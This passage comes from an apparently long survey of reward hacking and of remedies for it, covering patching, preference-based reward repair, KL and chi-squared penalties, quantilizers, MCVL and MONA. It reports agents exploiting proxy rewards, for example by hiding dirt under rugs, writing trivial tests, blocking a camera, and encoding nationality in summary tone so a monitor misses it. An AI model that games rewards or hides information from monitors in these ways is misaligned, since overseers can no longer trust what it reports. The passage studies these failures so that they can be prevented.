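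The formal definition uses a binary tree. Each branching point is labelled with a behaviour, and its two branches stand for "allowed" and "forbidden". The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some candidate. Littlestone proved that the best possible learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates this result using the modern name, Littlestone dimension.

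For a finite list, the dimension is at most log₂ of the number of candidates, and it can be much lower. For example, the million rules that each allow a single behaviour have a dimension of 1. An infinite list may have a finite or infinite dimension.

For some simple safety limits, no way of patching is certain to finish. Suppose a robot can grip with any force between 0 and 1, and any force above some unknown limit does damage. The opponent asks about a force of 1/2. If the designers call it safe, the opponent says that it does damage, which puts the limit below 1/2, and asks about 1/4 next. If they call it damaging, the opponent says that it is safe and asks about 3/4. The remaining interval always has a midpoint to ask about, so Sutherland and Hu conclude that the opponent can continue forever.

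This is less bad than it sounds. Each mistake halves the range in which a can lie, so after 20 mistakes the designers know a to within a millionth of the original range. If a force just above the limit does hardly any damage, the remaining exploits hardly matter. A sensor with 1,023 distinct readings also reduces the dimension to 10, by a finite version of Littlestone's example. For the same class of limits, *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives a bound of 2 when the learner chooses which case to judge next. Designers who choose the order in which they test forces may therefore do far better than designers who wait for exploits, because an agent that gains from the rule's errors behaves rather like the opponent.

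In the theory, a teacher tells the learner when its rule is right. Designers have no such teacher, but Angluin suggests testing the rule on random cases instead. If a rule fails in at least 1% of cases, the chance that 459 random cases reveal no failure is below 1%. But retraining changes which cases come up, and the next agent may spend all its time in the 1% where the rule fails.

### Learning a general patch from specific ones

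Stuart Armstrong proposes that the AI should generalise from the patches it is given. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its job and breaks a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue vase and, once that is forbidden too, a red one. Armstrong would give the robot the whole series of patches and have it learn what they are meant to prevent, so that its designers don't have to keep adding colours. He notes that even the first patch requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light. He also hopes that patches on many different subjects would let an AI infer restrictions quite unlike any of them, such as a ban on imprisoning small children.

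The mistake bounds show that this depends on which rules the robot considers. Suppose vases come in 20 colours. If any combination of colours might be forbidden, there are 2²⁰ candidate rules, and the designers may need a patch for every colour, because learning that white vases are protected gives the robot no evidence about blue ones. Now suppose the robot considers only 21 candidates, of which 20 protect a single colour and one protects all vases. Once it has been corrected for breaking vases of two different colours, only the rule protecting all vases remains. The robot learns this quickly only because it never considers the other combinations, and if the right rule is one of those, it will learn the wrong rule just as quickly.

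A preference for simple rules often helps, and "break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule that fits the patches isn't always the intended one. If the designers add a patch whenever they find a broken vase, then "let nobody find a broken vase" fits every patch equally well. The two rules differ only when the robot hides the pieces, and then the designers don't learn that they need another patch. Armstrong similarly worries that the AI might simply learn to manipulate the human, and he leaves open whether the method can avoid this.

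### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid writing a reward by hand. Although they could both drive, they didn't believe they could write down a reward for driving well. In their method, an expert demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's own, unknown reward.

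They assume that this reward is a weighted sum of k known features, equal to w\* · φ(s) in state s. Here φ(s) lists the features, each between 0 and 1, and w\* lists the unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. One feature might record whether the car is in the right-hand lane, and another whether it has just hit another car. Let μ(π) be the average discounted total of each feature under policy π, so the policy's value is w\* · μ(π), and let μ_E be the expert's totals. The algorithm runs as follows.

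1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise train the best policy for w, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Each policy πⱼ in the collection imposes a constraint on the weights:

w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t.

This is an instance of constraint generation, which adds constraints only when a trial solution shows that they are needed. It resembles patching because each new policy is the one that best exploits the current guess at the reward. But each new constraint applies to the guess, not to the policy's behaviour. One failure therefore counts against every weighting that rates that policy too highly, not just the current one.

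Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of iterations of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles this bound, while the number of states and policies doesn't appear in it at all. When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies it has found has feature totals within ε of the expert's. For any permitted weights, the difference in value is then

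|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The algorithm therefore does not need to find the true weights. Each run uses one policy drawn at random from the mixture, so the guarantee covers the average over the policies and not each policy individually. Designers who dislike that can inspect the mixture's policies, of which there are at most k + 1, and choose one.

In a simulated motorway test, one of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. After 30 iterations each, the algorithm imitated all five styles, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The method copies whatever behavior the expert's features capture, so its safety depends on the expert.

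It also depends on the features. If part of the true reward lies outside them, then under the theorem the result can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the size of that part. For example, if no feature records braking, the algorithm learns nothing from a driver who always brakes gently for the passengers' sake. So the loop provably ends, and it ends with the right result if the designers have already included features for everything important and only the weights are unknown.

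### Repairing a proxy with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the loop more directly. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction g to the designers' proxy reward, so the training reward is r_proxy + g. The designers also supply a reference policy, which might come from simple rules or from imitating people and need not be very good.

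1. Train a policy on the current reward, with g = 0 at the start.
2. Record runs of the trained policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit g to all the preferences collected so far, and return to step 1.

Many corrections fit the same preferences, because g can either lower the worse run's reward or raise the better one's. PBRR favours lowering the worse run's reward, and it discourages changes to runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The result is close to a patch, which takes reward away from an exploit and leaves other rewards unchanged. Both biases fade over the rounds, in case the proxy also undervalues some good behaviour.

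Two groups of theorems cover different versions of the method. One concerns regret, the total amount by which the policies tried over T rounds fall short of the best policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They assume that the true return of a run is a weighted sum of known features, with known bounds on the features and weights, and that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(G₂ − G₁)), where G₁ and G₂ are the true returns. This version of PBRR must also explore by sometimes comparing the two policies about which the data leave the most uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on the average shortfall per round. That bound tends to zero, but total regret may still grow forever, so the theorem doesn't rule out endless exploits that become rarer or milder.

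The other group covers the version that always compares the trained policy with the reference. If retraining produces the same policy as the round before, that policy is at least as good as the reference by the true objective. The main assumptions are that:

- people judge each run without error by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones;
- they compare every run that the two policies can produce;
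- the corrected reward agrees with every preference.

The trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so its runs have no shortfall under that reward. If people had preferred a reference run to one of these runs, the corrected reward would have to give the reference run a shortfall below zero, which is impossible. So people never preferred the reference. As a corollary, the corrected reward and the true objective are unhackable, in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, on the set containing only the trained and reference policies.

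That set is small, and a third policy may still exploit the corrected reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will ever stop changing, though its proof partly addresses this. Preferences stay in the data, so training cannot return to a policy worse than the reference once people have compared the two. If training always produces one of finitely many policies, only finitely many rounds can end with a policy worse than the reference. But the limit is the number of such policies, which is as large as the limit for patches that each ban a single strategy.

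PBRR does far better than this in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks with known faults in their proxies:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Resulting exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
| Giving insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Cheap treatment that harms the patient |
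| Controlling motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the slip road so that nobody can join |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | The agent visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |

After only two corrections, PBRR achieved more true reward than every rival method on three of the tasks and matched the best rival on traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every rival and outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. It also remained competitive with the rivals when the reference policy was random. These results are averages over three training runs, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward with some noise. The experiments therefore do not fully meet the assumptions of either group of theorems, and they do not show how well the method works with real people.

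The researchers also trained agents for longer on the finished rewards, which tests whether the repairs last. True performance held steady or improved for traffic and the pandemic, but eventually fell for insulin. The insulin repair held only for about as much optimisation as had gone into making it.

### A cleaning robot with a complete list of exploits

Osei built a setting in which the designer can list every exploit. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin. Before any training, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the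 true reward, while an honest policy scored 23.9 and 3.6.

The constraint attaches a cost of 1 to each covering and a cost of 1 to finishing an episode with undelivered dirt on board. In every episode,

rise in proxy reward = true reward + cost.

This holds because the proxy reward rises by 1 for each unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view, and the robot has then either covered that dirt, which adds 1 to the cost, or picked it up. Dirt it picked up either ends in the bin, which adds 1 to the true reward, or is still on board at the end of the episode, which adds 1 to the cost. Dirt the robot never touches changes none of these quantities. If a hard cap keeps the cost at or below K, the true reward is at least the rise in proxy reward minus K in every episode. With K = 0 the two are equal, so the robot cannot exploit the proxy.

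Osei trained with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost instead of a hard cap:

| Final episode | Proxy reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in proxy reward | 2 | 3 |
| Units delivered (true reward) | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units picked up but not delivered | 0 | 1 |

The penalty ended the covering and raised the true reward from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. Osei's discussion describes the final policy as free of both exploits, but a cost of 1 without any covering means that the robot still had one unit on board. (The final proxy score of 23 given for both agents also cannot be right, since the score rose by different amounts from the same start.)

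Discounting may help explain the undelivered unit. The identity adds up rewards at full value, but the agent discounts them by 5% per step. It gains 1 when it picks up dirt and loses 2 only at the end of the episode. If pickup happens 14 or more steps before the end, the discounted penalty is less than 1, so collecting dirt and never delivering it is still a net gain.

The penalised agent also trained for longer, 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards its original level even though the penalty was still in force. The penalty made honest cleaning the better choice, but the agent also needed the demonstrations to learn it. Both agents trained on a single fixed layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether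 the result carries over to other layouts.

The guarantee rests on having listed every way that dirt can disappear from the sensor's view. Substituting the identity into the penalised reward makes this plain:

proxy − λ · cost = true + (1 − λ) · cost.

With λ = 1, the right-hand side is the true reward, apart from a constant starting score. The designer has in effect written the true objective as the proxy minus everything wrong with it. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge of the grid, the guarantee would fail with no change in the recorded cost, because the proxy would rise while the true reward stayed the same.

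### Designers who revise by trial and error

Every result here assumes that each correction is right and is kept. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards in practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 reinforcement learning practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in the field an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent was supposed to spend as much time as possible well fed, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The reward consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

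Only 47% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy solved the task wherever the food and water were. When these were in adjacent corners, 83% succeeded, so many of the faulty rewards would have passed a test on an easy layout. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both. The best policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants similarly rated how good each state was in itself, forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over time.

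Revision often made things worse. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least on the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The correlation between the rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Designers who tune a reward until one agent behaves well therefore learn little about how the next agent will behave, and the patching loop trains a new agent every round.

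These findings are stronger evidence against revising a reward by hand than against patching in general. The participants were mostly students with an hour for one toy task, and they were trying to make an agent learn well, not to stop an exploit they had seen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that manual revision can eventually produce a usable reward, though slowly. Their method and the halving algorithm also check each new rule or reward against every earlier counterexample, a safeguard the participants lacked.

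## The case for limiting optimisation instead of listing exploits

Most of the remedies so far require somebody to describe what the agent did wrong, using a rule, a cost function or a preference between two runs. People who blame the optimisation itself would instead choose a trusted policy and limit how far training can move the agent from it. Most exploits that nobody has thought of are things the trusted policy seldom does, so the limit makes them rare or heavily penalised without anyone having to name them. The policies within such a limit usually still contain an open set, so the proxy stays hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but the hope is that the limit will bound the damage.

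### The KL penalty

Language-model training already does this in a mild form. The agent maximises

E[proxy reward] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Here π₀ is the trusted policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice with rewards r(a), the best policy chooses a with probability proportional to π₀(a) · e^(r(a)/β). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret this as updating a belief, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They show that without the penalty, training collapses the model onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs.

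Suppose honest work earns 4, an exploit earns 10, and the trusted policy uses the exploit once in 1,000 episodes. With β = 2, the best policy exploits in 2% of episodes, even though no constraint forbids the exploit. That share rises to 29% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.5. Like the size of a fixed penalty, the right β depends on how much the exploit earns. If the exploit earned 20, the agent would use it in 75% of episodes even with β = 2.

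If the proxy's errors are bounded, a cap on the KL divergence gives a firmer guarantee, which Wahi (2026) derives from a standard inequality in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. If the error on any output lies within a range of width M, the proxy's average overestimate can grow by at most M · √(KL/2). With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits that growth to 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, the full width of the range, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

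### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, link the strength of the penalty to the quality of the proxy. They observe that designers choose a proxy because it seems to match their aims in the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that the trusted policy visits, even if the two disagree completely everywhere else. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the trusted policy.

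This definition requires actual harm, whereas Skalse and colleagues require only one misranked pair of policies. The traffic task from the reward-repair experiments fits the harm-based definition. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. The correlation breaks down when automated cars block the slip road, which hardly any human driver does.

Let ΔP and ΔT be the gains in proxy and true reward over the trusted policy, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

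ΔT ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² compares the policies' occupancy measures, μ for the agent and μ₀ for the trusted policy, which are their discounted visit counts scaled to add up to 1:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ₀(s, a) − 1.

The bound follows from writing the proxy, in standardised units, as r times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Redistributing the agent's time can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any part of ΔP beyond the largest possible shift in the error must therefore come from the true reward.

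With r = 0.8, ΔP = 1 and χ² = 2, true reward must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If the agent moves further for the same gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and true reward may have fallen. A designer still has to estimate r, but can do so by judging ordinary behaviour, without imagining exploits.

The usual KL penalty differs from the chi-squared penalty in two ways. First, it grows more slowly as the agent's behaviour becomes rarer under the trusted policy. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time on something the trusted policy does 0.1% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.37 and χ² is 9.8. If the trusted policy does it only 0.001% of the time, KL rises to 0.83 and χ² to about 1,000. The chi-squared penalty, which takes the square root of χ², grows tenfold, while the KL penalty little more than doubles.

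Second, the usual penalty compares the actions chosen in each state and ignores which states the agent ends up in. In the insulin task, an agent can give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at every step. Its actions look almost the same, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound like theirs. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, comparing actions and comparing states are equivalent.

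Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the working method, called ORPO, trains a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's and estimates the divergence from its output. The table gives median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
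|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

Both penalties prevented the collapse without anyone having to list an exploit. On the insulin task, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, but only 11% on the pandemic task. These results also use the best penalty weight for each method, which designers wouldn't know without the true reward.

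Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the idea further by training the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation. They obtain the bound

ΔT ≥ r · ΔP − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − ΔP²),

which in the example above gives 0.20 instead of 0.19. The closeness of those numbers understates the practical difference, since the resulting agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all five test environments. Both proofs share an important condition, which is that the agent never does anything the trusted policy never does. Where the trusted policy has never been, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward might be.

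### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) caps the probability of each action. The designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do, and rank the actions by proxy reward. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, in proportion to the original probabilities. If D(a) is the trusted probability of action a, the quantilizer takes that action with probability at most D(a)/q, because restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probabilities of the remaining actions by 1/q.

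So an agent that samples from the top 10% can make any harm at most ten times as likely. A harm with a trusted probability of 0.001 has a probability of at most 0.01, even if nobody has thought of it and however high it scores on the proxy. Expected cost also rises by at most a factor of ten. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, reports a proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

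The limit also applies to good ideas. If proxy scores under the trusted distribution follow a normal curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| Share sampled | Highest probability of a harm that was 0.001 | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the trusted average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.1 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 | 3.37 |

Each step down the table allows ten times as much harm as the last and raises the score by less. If a brilliant solution occurs once in a million trusted actions, the 10% quantilizer finds it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

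The cap weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row, each with a trusted probability of 0.001. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately can make the disaster 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but ranking whole plans is harder. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a version of quantilization for multi-step problems and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

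Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied when the guarantee is useful. The paper treats the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown remainder that averages at least −k in human demonstrations. If the remainder is never positive, so that the proxy never understates the true reward, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the true reward is at most 0.5 below the average proxy reward. No other strategy has a better guarantee in this case. If the remainder has a lower bound but no upper bound, either plain imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If it has neither bound, only imitation has a guarantee.

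Carey then tried the method on three simulated games. Agents that fully optimised the proxy exploited it in all three: a car parked on a hill instead of heading for the finish, a hopping robot leaned forward until it fell, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every game. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the car game and at pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A quantilizer learns from only the best-scoring demonstrations, so it has fewer examples, and the network that imitates them adds errors.

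Best-of-N selection, a common shortcut, has a similar cap. A model produces N candidates and a scorer picks the best, so no output can become more than N times as likely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "hacking threshold" for such methods, beyond which stronger selection lowers true reward. It also identifies cases where true reward only rises, only falls, or falls before it rises, so stopping early isn't always right.

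Another way to soften selection is to choose at random among the high-scoring candidates instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied this to robot-control models with 75 candidates per choice. The unsteered model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time. The better settings raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the sampling unchanged and subtracts a penalty from scores with high estimated uncertainty. This can avoid penalising a novel answer whose quality is clear, provided the uncertainty estimate is high where the reward model is wrong.

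### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the trusted policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy.

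Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that these high scores are errors. An agent can raise that probability to 10/t and otherwise behave as before, which adds about 10 to its average proxy reward whatever t is. For t = 1,000, the KL divergence from the trusted policy is 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it is only 0.0003, because the agent exploits the error once in 100,000 episodes. Training barely changes its true reward. With a light tail, say a probability of e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 at either value of t, so the KL penalty discourages the exploit.

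Kwa and colleagues also prove that gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. To see which case applies, they examined two reward models for language. Scores for ordinary model-written text looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. If 1% of answers had used the best string, the average score would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

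That is reassuring about those two models but does not make the penalty sufficient. Other experiments have found that true quality falls as training optimises harder against such reward models. The theorem would rule this out if the errors were independent, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not, and that the features that inflate the score also make the text worse. They also note that heavy tails are common outside language, for example in financial returns. Clipping the reward removes the tail, but it leaves a trading agent with no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

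In the example with the 1/t³ tail, a chi-squared penalty would limit the exploitation that a KL penalty allows. The divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so rarer exploits incur a larger penalty. In general, the average proxy reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations, which limits the gain whenever the standard deviation is finite. A 10% quantilizer is also safe here, since it could raise the probability of the one-in-10¹⁸ event only to one in 10¹⁷.

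### Trusting an imitation

The trusted policy is often a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can undermine the guarantee even when the people are entirely trustworthy. The training data doesn't show what people would do in new situations, so a good imitator has to give some probability to many actions that they would never take. The agent can then choose one of those actions with a moderate KL penalty. If the imitator gives such a plan a one in a million chance, an agent that follows it with certainty has a KL divergence from the imitator of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, but an infinite divergence from the people, who would never follow it.

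Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that includes every computable pattern of behaviour and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. One such pattern is "act like these people until event E happens, then maximise reward". If E has never happened, past data cannot contradict this pattern. The KL divergence from switching to near-maximal reward after E therefore depends on the length of the descriptions of E and the reward, and more training data hardly raises it. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, and found that the agent exploited the probability the base model gives to simple behaviours. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic.

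The proposed remedy is an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. Nobody can yet run it at a useful scale. Current models are far from the idealised imitator, so the theorem is mainly a warning that improving their imitation won't by itself make a loose KL limit safe.

### What the limit actually controls

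Wahi argues that guarantees "depend on the quantity actually controlled", a point that applies to every limit in this section. His clearest example is prompts, the written instructions that developers revise to improve a language model's scores. Capping the number of edits looks like a KL penalty, but it limits the text instead of the behaviour, and one short line can change everything a model does. In one production system he describes, a revision raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored favourably. The model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

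Even a correctly measured distance is only a stand-in for harm, because a small step towards an exploit is worse than a large step away from it. Wahi gives an example with three worthless outputs, where the proxy wrongly awards 1 point to the second and the trusted policy picks each a third of the time. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and lowers the average error. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average error. Limits on distance therefore work best when the trusted policy almost never exploits the proxy. If it already does so in a third of its episodes, a 10% quantilizer may exploit the proxy in every episode.

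### Screening what the agent learns from

If the best honest policy is very different from the trusted one, a distance limit that blocks the exploits will block it too. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often this happens in four small grid worlds. They checked whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the best honest policy above both the trusted policy and the exploit. Often no weight did. In a world with rocks and diamonds, no weight worked in any of ten training runs, and in the tomato world, some weight worked in at most three of ten.

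Laidlaw and colleagues' good result in the tomato environment does not necessarily conflict with this, because Opryshko and colleagues compared only three fixed policies. Training with a penalty can produce a fourth policy that is better than the trusted one but not the best.

Their alternative, MCVL, limits what the agent learns from. It first learns a reward model and a value estimate from experience that contains no exploits. Then, whenever a new experience brings a reward the model didn't predict, MCVL does the following:

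1. Copy the agent and train the copy for a while without the new experience.
2. Train a second copy for just as long with the new experience included.
3. Score both resulting policies by the agent's current estimates.
4. Keep the experience only if including it does not lower the score.

In one test, the agent is a robot that should push a box upwards, but it gets a spurious 5 points for pressing a certain tile. A copy of the agent that learns from those points starts pressing the tile and pushes the box down. The agent evaluates the copy's policy using estimates it formed before it encountered the tile. By those estimates the policy is worse, so the agent discards the experience.

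If the estimates are within ε of the true return for both copies, accepting an experience leaves the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than it would be without it. The method also never rejects an experience that would improve the policy by more than 2ε. These guarantees hold for one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up.

In the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary training led to exploits. On the robot tasks, MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. Much of the benefit may come from the clean starting data, because freezing the reward model learned from those data, with no screening, did equally well on five of the seven tasks.

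Clean data can be hard to get. For the robot tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the exploit. For the grid worlds, the researchers built safe versions with the exploit removed, which requires already knowing what the exploit is. The method also misses faults that are present from the beginning. In Opryshko and colleagues' example, CoastRunners, circling to hit targets looks like progress if the reward model has learned that hitting them is good.

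### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead training optimises. Many exploits need several steps, with an early action setting up a reward that comes later. An ordinary agent learns the early action because the later reward reinforces it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on:

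choose a to maximise r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

In training, earlier actions get no credit for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so training doesn't encourage it to prepare an exploit, even one the overseer could never detect.

The researchers tested MONA on three tasks where ordinary training produced multi-step exploits. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinarily trained agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

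In the second, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

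In the third, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but training with MONA did not teach it to do this.

The overseer has to base approval on foresight. When the researchers instead based it on what happened after each loan summary, with a frozen copy of the model making the decision, the summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. Both language tasks had only two steps, so the evidence for long tasks comes from the box game.

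MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take one step, such as writing a program that prints the expected test results. It also keeps agents from learning good plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder until later in the game. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend monitoring and patching for now. They expect patching to stop working once agents find strategies that people can't recognise as exploits.

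### Lists of permitted actions

The strictest limit is a list of what the agent may do. It forbids everything else, including exploits that nobody has foreseen, whereas a patch forbids only one thing. The methods above contain a soft version of such a list. A quantilizer never takes an action that its trusted distribution gives zero probability, and a KL penalty is infinite for any policy that might take one.

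In the boat race, designers could permit only the clockwise move from each of the eight track cells. The boat could then only race, and the designers would never need to know that shuttling was possible. For larger systems, Farquhar and colleagues mention a data-centre controller that may do anything within a safe range of settings, and a computer-using agent that cannot permanently delete files. They think such limits suit settings where designers know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome.

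A list of permitted actions also blocks good solutions that nobody foresaw, and these errors are hard to find. If the list blocks work that people expect, somebody will complain and the designers can extend it, but nobody complains about the absence of a solution they have never imagined. For example, a list of moves that Go experts approved of would probably have left out AlphaGo's Move 37.

A list of permitted actions also does little to control their combined effect. If the designers of the boat race permit moves in all four directions, they permit every step of the shuttle. An agent with 20 permitted commands has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten, and the designers will have checked very few of them. If they permit whole sequences instead, the agent can carry out only plans they have already approved.

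## Whether a closed exploit reappears elsewhere: controlled tests

Limits on optimisation can also block useful behaviour, so designers still have reason to patch exploits. How much patching helps depends first on whether a closed exploit reappears elsewhere. Several research groups have tested this by closing exploits and recording what followed.

### Measuring displacement

A simple measure compares an agent trained with a patch to one trained without it:

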